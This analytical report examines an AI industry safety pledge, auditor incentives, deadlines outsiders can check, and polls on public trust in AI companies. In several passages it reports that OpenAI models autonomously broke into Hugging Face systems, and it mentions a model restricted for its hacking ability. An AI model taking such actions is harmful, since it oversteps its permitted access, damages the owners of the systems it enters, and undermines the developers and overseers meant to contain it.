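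Supporters can also answer that the pledge is only a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", which is plausible, since many standards begin weakly and improve. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety, which is harder to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons, and that kind of conflict makes a promise difficult to keep.

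### Reasons for doubt

Critics object mainly that the companies still make the important decisions themselves. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler argues for ensuring that AI developers' decisions serve the public interest. The article predates the Joint Commitment and criticizes self-regulation in general, but its argument also applies to a pledge under which each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race itself, because developers take risks and the public bears the harm.

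Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it, Stan reports. Defenders might argue that Congress has not passed a law and a voluntary audit is better than none. That is a good reason to accept the pledge for now, but it does not make the companies more likely to keep it. The pledge could even be a worry if officials come to see it as a substitute for a law.

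An auditor may also hesitate to criticise the company that pays it. Suppose Larkfield pays its auditor $5 million a year and would probably keep it for another four years, so a harsh report could cost the auditor $20 million. If a lenient report has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a public failure that exposes the auditor, a purely selfish auditor would be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $200 million. The Standards Authority's plan to set qualifications for auditors could help, since an auditor that lost its accreditation would lose all its AI clients at once. It would help more if the auditor reported to the Authority as well as to Larkfield's board.

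OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the intrusion, according to a New York Times report based on company emails and summarised by Duball. Executives reportedly asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If this is accurate, the staff who saw the danger lacked the authority to slow testing down. A new checking team will prevent a repeat only if it can delay work that executives want finished.

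OpenAI has since stopped training twice and built a way to halt jobs quickly. Those actions are much better evidence than an apology. But regulators, journalists and customers were watching closely at the time, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI would do the same under less scrutiny.

Some people closer to the industry doubt that new institutions are useful at all. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public concern without necessarily solving the problem. Others feared that the Standards Authority would make it harder for competitors, especially open-source developers, to take part in setting the rules. These criticisms are in tension, because a body too weak to affect its members would not be much of a barrier to anyone else unless customers or governments treated membership as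 proof of safety.

A lawsuit may put more pressure on OpenAI than the pledge does. Duball reports that claimants in a California class action accuse the company of breaking a state law on computer access and fraud through the Hugging Face intrusion. They argue that the models' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. If a court agreed, every developer would have a financial reason to contain its models, whether or not it had signed a pledge. Anthropic already warns investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But the case concerns harm that has already happened, and OpenAI could settle it without setting a rule for the rest of the industry.

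### What outsiders can check by the end of 2027

The deadlines set in December are the easiest promises to check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five for each company.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its leader, and whether the team can stop a test |
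| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, and who can dismiss it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published roadmap, and how specific its dates are |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards themselves, or a summary from the auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying | The date of the meeting, and who sits on the committee |

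The six companies made five promises each, or 30 in total. Only the six roadmaps have to be public. A company could meet the other deadlines without telling anyone outside the White House, and companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. A journalist could ask all six companies the same questions on 1 February and publish their answers. Judging by the 2024 election accord, some will reply in detail and others will not reply at all.

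Hiring an auditor is also much easier than finishing an audit, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. By the end of 2027, each auditor will have had about a year. A reasonable test is whether every company has by then completed at least one audit and published a summary of what the auditor examined, what problems it found and what the company changed. Because the controls are so new, outsiders should suspect that the audits were too narrow if all six auditors report no problems.

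The six signatories could be compared with large developers that did not sign, such as Amazon and Microsoft. If those two also hire similar auditors in 2027, customers or insurers may have caused the change, and the pledge may have added little. If only the signatories do so, that is some evidence that signing mattered, though the two groups already differed in other ways. A completed audit at SpaceX would be more surprising, and so more informative, than one at Anthropic, because xAI had no earlier White House commitment and received an F in the Future of Life Institute's July index, while Anthropic already allows outside reviews.

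The Standards Authority should exist by mid-2027 if its founders keep to their schedule. Outsiders will then be able to see whether Meta has joined, whether the Authority can fine or expel members, and whether it reports incidents by company or only in total. Requiring members to report incidents within a fixed number of days would be a clear improvement on the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange of warnings. The task force's 120-day period, which began around mid-October, should end in about February, when the administration will have to show whether it will do more than hold meetings and set deadlines.

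OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules will be harder to verify. OpenAI could publish a safety case with each major release, leaving out details that would help attackers, or let an auditor test whether its system halts a job in 35 seconds, as it is supposed to. Anthropic could let METR, whose staff already have access to its internal tools, confirm when pretraining began and whether researchers waited 14 days before using a new model. Without such checks, the public will mostly have to rely on the companies' own statements.

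A company could make the Dumfries House Principles checkable by publishing, for each of the ten, one action it will take and a deadline.

The second half of 2027 may be the most informative period, because the intrusion will be more than a year old and each signatory will probably have released several new models. If the promises depended mainly on public alarm, companies will probably be delaying audits, narrowing their scope or replacing critical auditors by then. It would be more encouraging if a company postponed a valuable release because its auditor or checking team objected, at a time when few outsiders were paying attention.

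## What opinion polls show about trust in AI company self-regulation

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies and want binding rules for them. We know much less about whether they believe particular safety promises, because pollsters have rarely asked. Polls can measure only how credible people find these promises, not how credible they are.

### Polls from September to November 2026

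In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of American adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed this. Only 24 per cent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45 per cent had none at all. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

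Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that Quinnipiac published these results the day after six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. But the interviews ended two days before the signing, so the 86 per cent were not judging that pledge. Quinnipiac's summary of the question also does not specify who would impose the standards. It could be a legislature or an industry body with the power to expel members.

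Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people in October to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48 per cent chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 33 per cent a new federal agency, and 21 per cent AI companies. Another 17 per cent trusted nobody on the list. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could fall into the most trusted group if people see it as a panel of experts, or into one of the least trusted if they see it as the companies themselves.

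Other autumn polls covered the government's role or the pace of development. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 per cent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but would rather slow development than stop it. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in an October AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

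On 13 November, YouGov asked Americans *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026). The question covers trustworthiness in general, so someone might rate these leaders untrustworthy because of job losses or their politics and still expect them to run a safety test they had promised.

Opinion in Britain is similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons have a negative view of AI companies. But tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* In the United States, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults found that 37 per cent thought AI companies did more harm than good, compared with 75 per cent for tobacco companies. Some of the distrust is not specific to AI.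 Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans on balance trusted themselves, their families and their friends, but distrusted every other entity on its list, including news organisations.

### Opinion before and after July 2026

A few pollsters asked similar questions before and after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The earlier Quinnipiac figures come from Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The May Economist/YouGov figures come from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the July figures come from YouGov (2026).

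| Opinion | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September |
| AI is advancing too fast (Economist/YouGov) | 71% in May | 63% in late July |
| I want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October |
| AI is a top-five issue for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7% in December 2025 | 11% in August, 16% in September, 21% in October |

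These figures do not show a clear shift in July. The share of people who believed AI does more harm than good rose 11 points in the year before the intrusion and then barely changed. That question is about daily life, which a break-in at another company's servers hardly affects. The share who thought AI was advancing too fast was eight points lower just after OpenAI identified its models as the cause than in May. The intrusion is unlikely to have reassured anyone, but the two polls may have worded the question differently, and some people may not yet have heard the news.

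Navigator's six-point rise in support for regulation looks more like an effect of the intrusion, but that may not be the only cause, and part of the rise may be chance. If Navigator interviewed 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on the change would be about four points, so the true rise could be between two and ten points.

Other developments in those ten months could also have increased support for regulation, as could worries about jobs. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Opposition to having a data centre nearby rose from 65 per cent in March to 72 per cent in September, Claims Journal reports, and many candidates in the midterm elections campaigned against the expansion of AI.

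Opinion was also already moving in this direction. In figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. At that pace, support for regulation would have risen by four or five points between December and October without any intrusion. The two questions are different, so this is only a rough guide, but it leaves little of the six-point rise to attribute to the intrusion.

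AI rose as a political priority mostly after August. By October, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, OpenAI had paused its training a second time, and the White House had held its signing ceremony. The intrusion may have helped cause some of those events and so influenced opinion indirectly. Even in October, 61 per cent of respondents chose inflation as a priority, about three times as many as chose AI. Companies judging the threat of regulation have to consider both how many voters want a law and how much those voters care about it.

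On some questions, support was already so high that it had little room to rise. In June, 89 per cent of people in Verasight's survey supported compulsory outside reviews of the most powerful models before deployment. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77 per cent of registered voters in May called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent.

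Interviewing the same people repeatedly would give a better comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February or March. The interviews finished two days before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the intrusion, so another round could show who had changed their minds since. Interviewers would still need to ask what respondents had heard about the intrusion, because other news that year could also have changed their minds.

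### Distrust, support for law and disbelief

People can distrust AI companies, want a law, or doubt a particular promise without holding the other two opinions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported compulsory standards and 74 per cent had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 12 per cent wanted the standards without expressing distrust. Among people who told Navigator that they love AI, 57 per cent wanted more regulation of it.

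People can also want AI regulated without expecting regulation to work. In May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet Navigator found that more Democrats (74 per cent) than Republicans (61 per cent) supported regulation.

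Of these polls, Verasight's came closest to asking about a promise, with a question about regulations proposed by AI companies. Only 9 per cent of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent were unsure. These answers are evidence of suspicion, but they don't show whether people expect companies to keep their promises, because the question was about proposed regulations rather than the companies' own conduct, and a company can keep a promise for selfish reasons.

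Americans seem to think that AI companies have more than one motive. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78 per cent agreed that the companies were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, and 71 per cent agreed that they were doing so to make scientific and medical advances. In the experiments on early and late corporate action, people likewise accepted that a company could be both principled and commercially minded.

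### How wording changes the answers

The share of people who seem to trust AI companies depends on what they are trusted to do and what the alternatives are.

| Answer favourable to AI companies | Share |
|---|---|
| I have a lot of trust or some trust in their leaders (Quinnipiac, September) | 24% |
| They are among the three entities I most trust to regulate AI (Navigator, October) | 21% |
| They should generally have the final say in safety disputes with the government (Verasight, June) | 15% |
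| I trust Anthropic more than the government to decide whether a model is safe (Verasight, June) | 14% |
| Their proposals for regulation are mainly meant to protect the public (Verasight, June) | 9% |

Trust can be higher when a poll names a person. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an August survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. In it, 35 per cent trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella to act responsibly on AI, the best result among the nine executives listed, while 69 per cent chose "don't trust" for OpenAI's Sam Altman.

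Poll results change a lot when people can say they are unsure. Verasight found that 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, 15 per cent wanted companies to have it, and 35 per cent were unsure. If the unsure group had to choose and split in the same proportions as the rest, about 77 per cent would favour the government. On whether to trust Anthropic or the government to judge a model, 56 per cent said they did not know enough to have an opinion, so a poll without that option would report a firm public view that most people do not hold.

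The alternatives a poll offers matter as much. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 per cent of voters supported a bipartisan government agency, but in Navigator's poll only 33 per cent of adults put a new federal agency among their three choices. The samples differ, and "bipartisan" is an appealing word, but Navigator also let people choose independent experts. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, but preferred the same standards to a ban on more powerful systems by only 66 per cent to 21.

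The institute is an advocacy group, and its description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, which are goals that are hard to oppose. When it asked about voluntary and required reviews of AI models, voters preferred required ones by 65 per cent to 22. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also gave Republican voters the option of no testing before release. Mandatory testing got 71 per cent and voluntary testing 17, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The preference for mandatory checks is therefore fairly consistent, though neither group asked about a voluntary scheme with outside auditors, which is what the Joint Commitment promises.

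Mentioning a drawback made surprisingly little difference to support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of respondents supported standards after being told they might slow AI down, close to the 89 per cent who backed outside reviews in Verasight's survey without such a warning.

Verasight measured one effect of wording by giving randomly chosen halves of its sample different versions of a question about making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was 64 per cent when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the sponsor and 69 per cent when it mentioned only "a Senator". With about 850 people in each group, this five-point gap is close to what chance could produce, but the method is sound and would work equally well for testing the effect of a promise's date.

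### A poll question about timing

None of these polls asked whether a safety promise is more believable if a company made it before an incident. A pollster could test this by randomly giving each respondent one of two versions of the following question, which differ by one word.

> An AI company has promised that outside experts will test each of its new models before release. It made this promise one month **[before / after]** another company's AI model broke into a hospital's computer network. How likely do you think it is that the company will keep this promise for the next three years?
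>
> Very likely / Somewhat likely / Not very likely / Not at all likely / Not sure

The company is unnamed and the incident happens at a different company, which should keep existing opinions and blame from affecting the answers. Both versions mention the break-in, because a reminder of it could reduce trust by itself. The promise is also almost equally old in both, so the promise made before the break-in doesn't seem better tested.

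Both groups should then be asked how much they trust AI companies in general and whether the law should require such tests. Asking these questions afterwards would keep them from influencing answers about the promise. Comparing the two groups' answers to the legal question would show whether the date of a promise affects demand for regulation.

The sample would have to be large. If Quinnipiac had split its 1,202 respondents in half, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about seven points. Reducing that margin to three points would take roughly 6,500 respondents.

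Suppose 35 per cent of the "before" group and 27 per cent of the "after" group thought the company was likely to keep its promise. Promising early would then raise that share by eight points, but nearly two-thirds of the "before" group would still not expect the company to keep its promise. The company would probably gain more from giving people a reason to believe it, such as a published audit, than from having promised early.
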